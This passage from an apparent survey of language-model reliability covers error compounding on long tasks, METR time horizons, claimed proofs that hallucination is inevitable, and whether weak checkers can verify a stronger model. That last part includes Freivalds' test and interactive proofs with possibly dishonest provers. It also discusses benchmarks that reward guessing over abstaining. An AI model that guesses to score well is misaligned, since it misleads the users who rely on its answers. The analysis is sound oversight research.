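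Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, even for models that were almost perfect at the start. To find out why, the researchers edited the history to contain more or fewer wrong totals. The more errors a model saw in its own earlier answers, the more it made at the same point in the task, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models still showed this effect, but models trained to reason before answering were largely immune.

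The constant-rate formula can be too optimistic for a model that answers directly. Reasoning models are also transformers but don't have this problem, which suggests that it comes from how a model has been trained and used.

### The Deterministic Horizon

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) makes the stronger claim that models lose track of an exact state after a few dozen steps because of their architecture.

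The main test is a puzzle in which the model must put a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. Any sequence of swaps that reaches the target counts as correct. A puzzle's depth, the smallest number of swaps that solves it, ranged from 1 to 60. The test covered twelve models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Depending on the condition, the models reasoned freely, were told the puzzle's depth, were encouraged to reason at greater length, or used a program that solves the puzzle exactly.

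The "horizon" is the depth at which a model's unaided accuracy drops to 50%. It ran from 19 for the smallest model to 31 for o3-mini. The accuracy figures here are for puzzles deeper than 20:

| Model | Unaided | With the solver | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.2% | 76.1% | 19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.6% | 85.2% | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 89.7% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8% | 93.6% | 27 |
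| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7% | 93.1% | 29 |

The horizon is a rough summary at best. Llama-3.3-70B has a longer one than GPT-4o but did worse on the same deep puzzles.

Access to the solver raised accuracy on the deep puzzles from 17–42% to 76–94% across all twelve models. However, the solver does the entire puzzle, and the model only has to enter the problem and copy out the answer. Guo and colleagues say the gain is an upper bound on what tools can add. The 6–24% of puzzles that models still got wrong were due to formatting and copying errors, which can occur even when the solver is perfect.

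The data count against a constant error rate. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10. A constant rate that fits this figure, about 2.5% per step, predicts 47% at depth 30 and 29% at depth 50. The actual figures were 34% at depth 30 and less than 10% beyond 50. Guo and colleagues fit a curve in which the error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, to about 5% by step 30. They also found that one error makes the next more likely. But they inferred the rates from final accuracy instead of measuring them step by step, and in a fifth of the failures they analysed, the model stopped too early, which isn't a tracking error.

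The case for an architectural ceiling is much weaker. It rests mostly on a fine-tuning experiment that raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The experiment used one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 5,000 worked solutions, and the paper acknowledges that it would take larger models and datasets to distinguish a capacity limit from a shortage of data. Guo and colleagues set 5 points as the gain to expect if the architecture weren't the obstacle, but they chose that threshold themselves. Telling models the optimal number of swaps raised accuracy by 5.7 points on average, which is above the threshold.

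The paper's theory doesn't establish a ceiling either. Guo and colleagues derive a bound on how many states attention can distinguish. For GPT-4o, using guessed dimensions, the bound is about 2¹⁸⁴²⁵ states, while tracking 16 items takes only about 2⁴⁴. They therefore propose instead that attention spreads out as the text gets longer, so each step retrieves the state less cleanly. The spreading they measured accounts for roughly 11% of the growth in errors that their model requires. They attribute the rest to a decline in attention to the relevant tokens, which they didn't measure.

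Guo and colleagues also report that the horizon grows with the square root of the model's width, but this trend is based on four models, and parameter count fits the data at least as well. o3-mini has the longest horizon, 31, although it is smaller than o3, whose horizon is 29. They attribute this to o3-mini's reasoning strategies. If strategy can change the horizon, then the architecture does not fix it at 31.

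A transformer of fixed size can provably track five cups through any number of swaps if it writes down each arrangement, and the small transformers in *Ceiling of a Task* learned to do so on similar problems. Tracking sixteen items is harder than tracking five, but no theorem puts the limit near 30 steps. *The Deterministic Horizon: Impossibility Results as Design Specifications* (2026), a separate work with the same main title, calls its own version of the horizon "a capacity phenomenon, not an expressivity impossibility". Its proof that accuracy collapses beyond the horizon relies on assumptions about how errors grow, and how they grow is the question in dispute.

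Guo and colleagues' practical advice is better supported than their explanation. At a target of 95% instead of 50%, their fitted curve for GPT-4o gives a horizon of about 2.4 steps. Whatever caused the errors, a program would have been a better choice than that model for exact bookkeeping.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A more public version of this argument began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

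The models solved small puzzles but none above a certain size. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Tower of Hanoi, that size was around ten disks, or 1,023 moves. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt hardly helped.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed an AI model as co-author and which he later described as partly a joke. He made three objections. Long solutions don't fit within a model's output limit, and some of the models' answers mentioned this. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. And models could handle 15 disks when asked for a short program that prints the moves.

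The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct. The one about output limits explains less than Lawsen suggested. At ten tokens per move, ten disks need about 10,000 tokens, and the models had 64,000. They would reach the limit at around 13 disks. A Spanish team later tested both objections in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When the team let models give the moves in small batches, the models still had trouble at about eight disks. On solvable river crossings, models could handle more than 100 pairs of travellers.

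The sudden collapse is less mysterious than it looks, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Suppose a model gets one move in a thousand wrong, at every size. The formula gives 88% success with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. On a graph with the number of disks along the bottom, that looks like a model hitting a wall, although its skill at each move hasn't changed. (The formula doesn't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles. They may have been giving up.)

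No theorem about transformers' limits predicts these failures. In the shortest solution, which disk moves at step *n* depends only on how many times *n* can be divided by 2. Twelve can be divided by 2 twice, so the third-smallest disk moves at step 12. Where the disk goes follows a similarly simple pattern. The Apple paper documents how often certain models failed in 2025 when they had to write out very long lists. Those failure rates are useful to know, but they are not facts about what transformers can compute.

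### A million moves by voting

Later in 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model that doesn't reason at length before answering, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reports that every one was right.

They made a fresh call to the model for each move and gave it only the rule for choosing moves, the current position and the previous move. Without a long history, the model couldn't condition on its own mistakes. They also asked for each move repeatedly until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other, and threw out answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, since these were often signs of confusion.

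If the model is right with probability *p* and all its wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, an answer that wins by *k* votes is right with probability *p*ᵏ/(*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ). Without voting, a model that gets 1% of moves wrong has practically no chance of completing a million moves without an error. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million per move, which gives a 34% chance of a perfect run. A lead of four cuts it to about one in a hundred million and raises the chance to 99%, using about four calls per move. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs only a few more votes per step.

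This refutes the claim that an error rate of 1% per step makes million-step tasks impossible, but it relies on two added premises. First, people had already broken the task into steps and supplied the rule for each one, so the model didn't have to plan. Second, the model's most common answer has to be right at every step. If its most common answer is wrong at even one of the million positions, voting makes failure there nearly certain. Voting on each step is harder to apply to software projects and scientific research, which don't come divided into steps with a handful of possible answers.

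### METR's time horizons

For less artificial work, the best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the time people needed. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which its curve crosses 50%.

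*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In the compounding formula, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a halving of the effective error rate. Even if the formula held exactly for each model, it would not limit how long the next model's horizon could be.

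A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length, and it is dependable only on much shorter tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Extrapolating from these figures, the 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds if the fitted curve kept its shape. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR still expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar pace.

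The compounding formula can be checked against the same two figures for GPT-5. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of a task, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but GPT-5's is 25 minutes. A constant risk would also imply a 6% success rate on nine-hour tasks, but the fitted curve gives about 24%. GPT-5 therefore does worse than the formula predicts on short tasks and better on long ones, as one would expect if tasks differ in difficulty for reasons other than length.

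Repeated runs support this. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. With a third of tasks out of reach, the success rate can't exceed about 67% with any number of attempts, even if there is a reliable way to recognise success. If the agent instead had a 50% chance on every task, five attempts would raise the rate to 97%. Stronger models show a similar gap between the tasks they sometimes solve and those they solve reliably. According to a March 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four of them reliably.

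The horizons are also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Long tasks are scarce and hard to time. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the set it introduced in January, and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rapid growth is therefore much better established than any particular horizon.

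METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the agents it tests do worse on messier tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, and finds that the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer at 80% success. The extrapolation isn't METR's and probably accounts for some of the gap. But a gap that large is reason enough not to assume that a horizon measured on a benchmark will hold in a workplace.

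A developer who needs high reliability on a particular kind of task has to measure it on that kind of task, and can use the compounding formula to work out how many trials that takes. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 299 independent trials without a failure. It therefore takes about 300 failure-free trials to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

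## Whether hallucination is mathematically inevitable

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states as fact, such as an invented court case. Journalists and researchers often report that hallucination has been proved mathematically inevitable. The claim rests on two unrelated kinds of proof, neither of which depends on how transformers work. Computability proofs show that for any computer program, one can define a set of correct answers under which the program gets infinitely many questions wrong. Statistical proofs show that a model trained only to predict text will state falsehoods about rare facts, at a rate that can be estimated from its training data.

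### Defining the truth to defeat every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that returns a string for every input string. They assume a ground-truth function *f* that gives the one correct output for each input. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from *f* on at least one input. This definition is much broader than the usual one. A wrong sum counts as a hallucination, and so does "I don't know", unless *f* gives that as the correct output.

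The proof uses diagonalisation, like the hierarchy theorems for chain of thought. First, list all the models in some large set, such as all programs that run in polynomial time, and treat each stage of a model's training as a separate model. Then list all possible inputs. For input number *i*, define the correct answer as something that none of the models from 0 to *i* outputs. In this small example, the answers are whole numbers and *f* takes the smallest one still available:

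| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Correct answer *f* | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

On input 2, models 0, 1 and 2 answer 1, 0 and 2, so the correct answer is defined as 3, which none of them gave. Model 2 is right on inputs 0 and 1 but wrong from input 2 onward. Model 1,000 might get the first thousand inputs right, but it is wrong on all later ones. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on infinitely many inputs. The function *f* is computable, because a program can run the models and pick an answer they didn't give.

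The construction starts from the models' answers, rather than from a fact about the world, and defines the truth, *f*, to differ from those answers. If the first thousand models all answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, and that question comes up at number 999, then *f* gives some other answer. The theorem shows that for every model there is some possible truth on which it fails. Concluding that real models must hallucinate about the real world requires the further premise that the actual truth is one on which they fail. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real world, but this doesn't establish that premise.

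The theorem also applies to every computer program, including spreadsheets and search engines, so it gives no reason to trust language models less than other software. Xu and colleagues nevertheless present it as a direct corollary that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids, such as human control, although the same reasoning would apply to any software.

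The paper makes two concessions that narrow its claim considerably. Its theorem for individual models doesn't apply once a model gets information about the truth from a database or tool, as many deployed models do. The paper also concedes that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, although its own definition would count that silence as an error.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, adopt the stronger reading. They call hallucination-free models "mathematically impossible" and conclude from the infinite number of errors that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". Their proof that each model makes infinitely many errors has a mistake: it pairs input number *k* with model number *k* mod (*k* + 1), which always equals *k*, so it guarantees only one error per model. The version by Xu and colleagues is correct, so the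 theorem stands. But "pervasive" doesn't follow from it, because infinitely many errors can still be a tiny fraction of all outputs, just as there are infinitely many multiples of a trillion but they make up only one in every trillion whole numbers. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) also repeats the theorem as proof of "an innate limitation".

Mohsin and colleagues give a better example, the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop running. The correct answer doesn't depend on any model's output. Suppose a model always answered yes or no and was wrong about only finitely many programs. Adding a table of corrections would turn it into a perfect method for the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. So the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs. The argument doesn't apply to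 a model that can answer "I can't tell", and it doesn't establish an error rate for the programs people actually write.

### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suppose half of all prompts are input 0, a quarter are input 1, an eighth are input 2, and so on. The construction forces model 20 to err on input 20 and every later input, but those inputs together make up only about one prompt in a million.

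Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turn this observation into a theorem. They prove that a training method exists that can push the probability of hallucination below any target, whatever the true answers are. Their result is compatible with the one by Xu and colleagues, because an infinite set of inputs can have as small a probability as you like. It requires the following:

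- Every answer in the training data is acceptable.
- The training questions are independent random draws from the same distribution as the questions users will ask.
- There is enough training data.
- To know in advance how much is enough, the developer must also have a bound on how often long inputs occur. Without one, the error rate still falls below any target eventually, but nobody can say beforehand when.

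These premises are hard to meet. Text from the web contains errors, users' questions change over time, and an attacker chooses prompts deliberately instead of drawing them at random. The biggest problem is the amount of data required. The method in the proof memorises each training question with its answer and returns a blank for anything else, so it has to see nearly every question in advance. Even if inputs use only 27 symbols and are rarely longer than 20 characters, the formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples, which is more than a thousand times what could have been gathered by collecting a billion examples a second since the Big Bang.

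No training method can avoid this data requirement in every case. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with too little data, every training method has an expected error rate of at least one half for some choice of true answers and some distribution of questions. To do better, a method has to exploit patterns in language, and the theorem makes no assumptions about those patterns.

The reply achieves its stated purpose of showing that the diagonal argument can't explain the hallucinations people see in practice, but it gives no reason to expect a low error rate from any particular model. Its memoriser also illustrates another way to avoid hallucination, which is to decline to answer. If a blank counted as declining, the memoriser would never hallucinate, even after ten training examples, because it gives only answers it has stored.

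### Facts that appear once in the training data

Unlike the computability proofs, the statistical ones give a hallucination rate. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, which you can't work out from any rule or pattern, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Their result is about base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had the post-training that turns them into assistants.

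A base model is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies in real text. For example, statements that it generates with a probability of one in a million should appear, on average, once per million statements in real text. If 30% of new statements about lunches report facts that are absent from the training data, then about 30% of a calibrated model's statements about lunches must also report things absent from that data. The training data doesn't show which of these are true, and there are far more false possibilities than true ones, so nearly all of that 30% will be false.

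A method that goes back to Turing estimates the share of unseen facts by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If we remove one training statement at random, the chance that the remaining data never mentions its fact is the share of statements whose fact appears only once. A new statement is in almost the same position as the removed one, so this share approximates the chance that its fact is unseen.

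With *n* training statements, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

For example, suppose a model is trained on a million statements about lunches, 300,000 of which give a fact that appears nowhere else, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every true fact. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound is 0.30 − 0.0003 − 0.007, so at least 29% of the lunch statements it generates are false. With a miscalibration of 0.1, the minimum falls to about 19%. With a miscalibration of 0.3, the bound is below zero, so it no longer implies that the model generates any false statements.

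No general lower bound could be much higher, because Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no greater than the share of facts seen once. The bound assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This fails if facts follow a pattern that a model can learn, as when people eat predictable lunches. *Innovation* (2026) notes that under a weaker assumption the error term grows with the amount of training data, until the bound becomes vacuous.

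Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable. They find no statistical reason for a model to err on arithmetic, which follows rules, or on facts that the training data repeats many times. The titles of books and articles usually appear in many places, so the theorem doesn't explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Such references may come from a model's limited capacity to store facts.

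*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". This version also works for birthdays, which have only 364 wrong dates for each right one. In the earlier formula, the third term would be 300/364, or 0.82, too large for the bound to be useful. If 20% of a billion training examples give a birthday that appears only once, a calibrated base model gets at least 18.9% of birthdays wrong. With a million examples and the same 20%, the guaranteed minimum is 7.7%.

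### Where the type of model matters

Kalai and colleagues also show how a limit on what a model can compute would lead to errors. For multiple-choice questions with *C* options, they prove that a model's error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/*C*) times the lowest error rate it could achieve, with any weights, when classifying answers as right or wrong.

One example is a trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two. It must choose "her mind" or "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". Both prompts end with the same two words, so the model makes the same predictions for both. Even with the best weights, it classifies completions as right or wrong no better than chance, an error rate of one half. With two options, the formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × ½ × ½ = ½ for the completions it generates.

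A result about the limits of transformers could be used in the same formula only if it included an average error rate, and most such results don't include one.

Written reasoning can remove such errors. DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Part of the difficulty is that the model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens instead of individual letters, which is unrelated to how rare a fact is.

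### Guessing and abstaining

It is easy to build a system that never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable: "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." The question-answering system escapes the statistical bound because it isn't calibrated. Post-training can also make a language model less calibrated. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so after it.

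Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of how developers test models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday is right one time in 365, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

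Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state how confident the model should be before it answers. For a threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). If a model is 60% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 90%, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer. They want established benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if all the others still rewarded guessing.

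The mathematics here is simple and correct, but it proves only that the incentive to guess exists. How much of today's hallucination comes from that incentive is an empirical question that a count of ten benchmarks doesn't settle. *Nature* published a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), which keeps the argument that accuracy-based tests reward unwarranted guessing.

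Abstaining prevents hallucination only if the model can detect when it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models' internal activations carry some information about whether their statements are true, but no theorem guarantees that this information is reliable enough to decide when to abstain. Search tools help by supplying missing facts, but when a search is inconclusive, the usual way of grading answers still rewards a guess.

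### Rates in 2026

Current models differ widely in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures recall of facts in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined to answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

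Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, 68%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 46, so it must get about 22% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't answer correctly, is therefore about 69% (22 out of 32). Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. That score and its hallucination rate imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 thus gives about nine more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

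When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above 0. The top score has therefore risen by about 50 points in a year, even though the new version dropped questions that had become too easy. However, a low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge, because a model can achieve one by declining nearly every question it can't answer. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard for the previous version, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%.

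The hallucination rate can even be zero on smaller tests. Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own biography, and several, including those in the GPT-5 family, made no false statements. A test on one person's life is weak evidence about other subjects, but it shows that a model need not hallucinate every time it is asked about an obscure topic.

Developers' own hallucination figures can be hard to interpret. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test at 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On launch day the company changed these figures to 2% and 9.4%, then changed them back. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the accompanying documentation doesn't give the number of test questions. OpenAI's 4.2% can't be assumed to be comparable to Argon's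 4%, because they come from different tests and nothing in the published figures shows that they measure the same thing.

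## Whether one model can check another's work

Developers often deal with a model's errors by having a second model check its work. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that this can't work in general, because a language model does too little computation to carry out hard tasks or verify them. WIRED reported the paper in January 2026 as a mathematical case against AI agents. Most steps of the argument fail, but working out why leads to a well-developed theory of what a weak checker can verify.

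### An argument from operation counts

For an input of *N* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, attention compares every pair of tokens and so takes about *N*²·*d* operations. Sikka and Sikka treat this as the model's entire computing budget. They report that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, performs exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens, whether the prompt asks about renewable energy or poses an equation. Their argument then goes as follows:

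1. Many tasks take more than *N*²·*d* operations. Examples include listing every string of a given length and multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices by the schoolbook method, which takes about *n*³ operations.
2. The time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965, shows that algorithms can solve more problems if they have more time. A model, or an agent built on one, will therefore "unavoidably hallucinate" on a task that takes *n*³ operations or more.
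3. Checking the answer to such a task generally takes as long as doing the task, so a second model can't check the first one's work.

### Where the argument breaks down

*N*²·*d* is the number of operations needed to produce one token, not a whole answer. A model that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 50,000 does about 51,000²·*d* operations of attention, even if the software reuses earlier results. That is about 2,600 times the supposed limit of 1,000²·*d*. In a discussion of *Hallucination Stations* on the forum Lobsters, the commenter hwayne compares the mistake to arguing that a processor can't sort a list because it does a fixed amount of work per clock cycle.

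The formula also underestimates the computation in a single pass. That Llama model uses 3,072 numbers per token, so *N*²·*d* is less than 900,000 for 17 tokens, while the measured count is about 120,000 times higher. Most of the computation on a short prompt is multiplying vectors by the model's weights, a term that Sikka and Sikka drop because they have long prompts in mind.

The matrix example fails because the prompt is too long. If each entry takes at least one token, a prompt with two *n*-by-*n* matrices has a length *N* of at least 2*n*² tokens. *N*² is then at least 4*n*⁴, which is more than the *n*³ steps schoolbook multiplication takes. For two 100-by-100 matrices, *N*² is at least 400 million, while schoolbook multiplication takes a million steps.

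The time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems need the extra time, but not that matrix multiplication or any other familiar task is one of them. Even if a known method takes *n*³ steps, a faster one may exist. Sikka and Sikka even claim that a model can't work out how many strings of length *k* can be made from *n* tokens, because listing them takes exponential time, but the answer is *n*ᵏ, which takes one line of arithmetic.

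They also suspect that reasoning models don't escape the limit, for two reasons: each token still takes only *N*²·*d* operations, and models can't write enough tokens for many tasks. The first reason doesn't help, because a long computation is a series of small steps, and a transformer that writes polynomially many tokens can solve every problem in P. The second is right about some tasks. A model with a budget of 64,000 tokens can't list all the roughly one billion strings of 30 zeros and ones. But that task is also impractical for a person, who would need 34 years at one string per second, and a two-line program can print them all.

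Agents can usually run such a program, and the program's operations don't count against the model's budget. Vishal Sikka, who co-wrote the paper, accepts this point and told WIRED that people can build components around a language model that overcome its limits. The paper also acknowledges that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". The theorem's claim about agents therefore applies to few of them, since most have tools and many work in teams.

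A narrower version of the result is correct. A transformer of fixed size that answers yes or no in one pass does about *N*² steps. The time hierarchy theorem shows that there are yes/no problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in about *N*³ steps but that no such transformer can solve at every length. Unlike the limit on the five cups, this limit doesn't depend on a conjecture. If the model may write *T* tokens, the bound rises to about (*N* + *T*)² steps, so the model still can't solve these problems at every length if *T* grows only in proportion to the length of the prompt.

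### Finding an answer and checking it

The third step matters most for oversight, but Sikka and Sikka assert it without proof. They claim that a procedure for verifying an *n*³ task would itself need at least *n*³ time. As hwayne points out in yonkeltron's thread, they confuse the time needed to solve a problem with the time needed to verify a solution. For example, a completed Sudoku takes a minute to check, no matter how long it took to solve.

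When an answer is only yes or no, checking it is as hard as solving the problem, because anyone who can tell whether "yes" is correct can solve the problem that way. A checker that answers in one pass therefore can't check such answers to problems that are too hard for it to solve in one pass. This is a good reason to require evidence with answers.

Matrix multiplication, one of the paper's examples, is much easier to check than to do. Suppose a model outputs *C* as the product of two *n* × *n* matrices, *A* and *B*. A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, where *r* is a random vector of 0s and 1s. The two are always equal if *C* is correct. Each trial requires three matrix-vector multiplications of about *n*² operations each, or about 3*n*² in total.

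For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the model gives the last entry as 13. There are four possible choices of *r*:

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Missed |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Caught |

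Each trial misses a wrong product at most half the time. Suppose a column contains an error and every entry of *r* is fixed except the one for that column. Switching that entry between 0 and 1 changes the mismatch in the affected row, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. Twenty independent trials therefore all miss an error with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the twenty trials take about 6 billion operations, compared with a trillion for schoolbook multiplication.

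Because the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, Freivalds' test is faster than any method of multiplying very large matrices. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that OpenAI's proof of this also shows that the product takes at least *n*²·²⁵/2 multiplications or divisions for every *n*. Twenty trials of Freivalds' test take only 20*n*² multiplications, because multiplying a matrix by a vector of 0s and 1s requires only addition. By this count, checking provably takes less work than multiplying once *n* exceeds about 2.6 million. For smaller matrices, it still takes far less work than the schoolbook method.

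Sikka and Sikka's main example of a task too hard to check is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through *n* cities. With 20 cities there are 19!/2 routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. Sikka and Sikka assume a checker can't use any shortcuts and so has to compare the claimed route with all the others.

Dynamic programming gives an exact answer without checking every route. For each set of cities visited so far and each possible last city, it keeps only the shortest route, because the best way to continue doesn't depend on the order of the earlier stops. This takes about 20² × 2²⁰ steps, or 4 × 10⁸, which a laptop can do in seconds. The small Llama model does about 260 times as many operations when it processes 17 tokens. That is enough operations to find the tour, though the model may still be unable to find it in one pass.

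Proving that a tour is optimal becomes hard as the number of cities grows. Dynamic programming would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps for 50 cities and 10³⁴ for 100. If P and NP differ, no method can prove optimality in polynomial time for every set of distances. But that limit also applies to people and ordinary software, and only in the worst case. In 2006, for example, researchers finished proving that a tour of 85,900 points was optimal. A delivery company rarely needs such a proof. Checking that a route visits all 20 cities and is shorter than 1,500 km takes about 20 additions.

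### Certificates and interactive proofs

A certificate is a piece of evidence that an ordinary algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, a route shorter than 1,500 km is a certificate for the claim that such a route exists. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares checking a certificate to reading a proof in a book, where the reader can't ask questions. This kind of checking works only if the task has short certificates and the solver can find them. Nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that can always prove that no route is shorter than a given length, and most specialists doubt that one exists.

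A checker that can ask questions can verify much more. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier, which uses random numbers to choose its questions. The proof system is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of every true claim, and sound if any prover, however powerful or dishonest, has at most a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false claim. According to *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

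The central technique reduces a huge sum to a check at a single random point. Let *f*(*x*, *y*) = 2*xy* + *x* + 3, and suppose the prover claims that the four values of *f* with *x* and *y* equal to 0 or 1 add up to 16:

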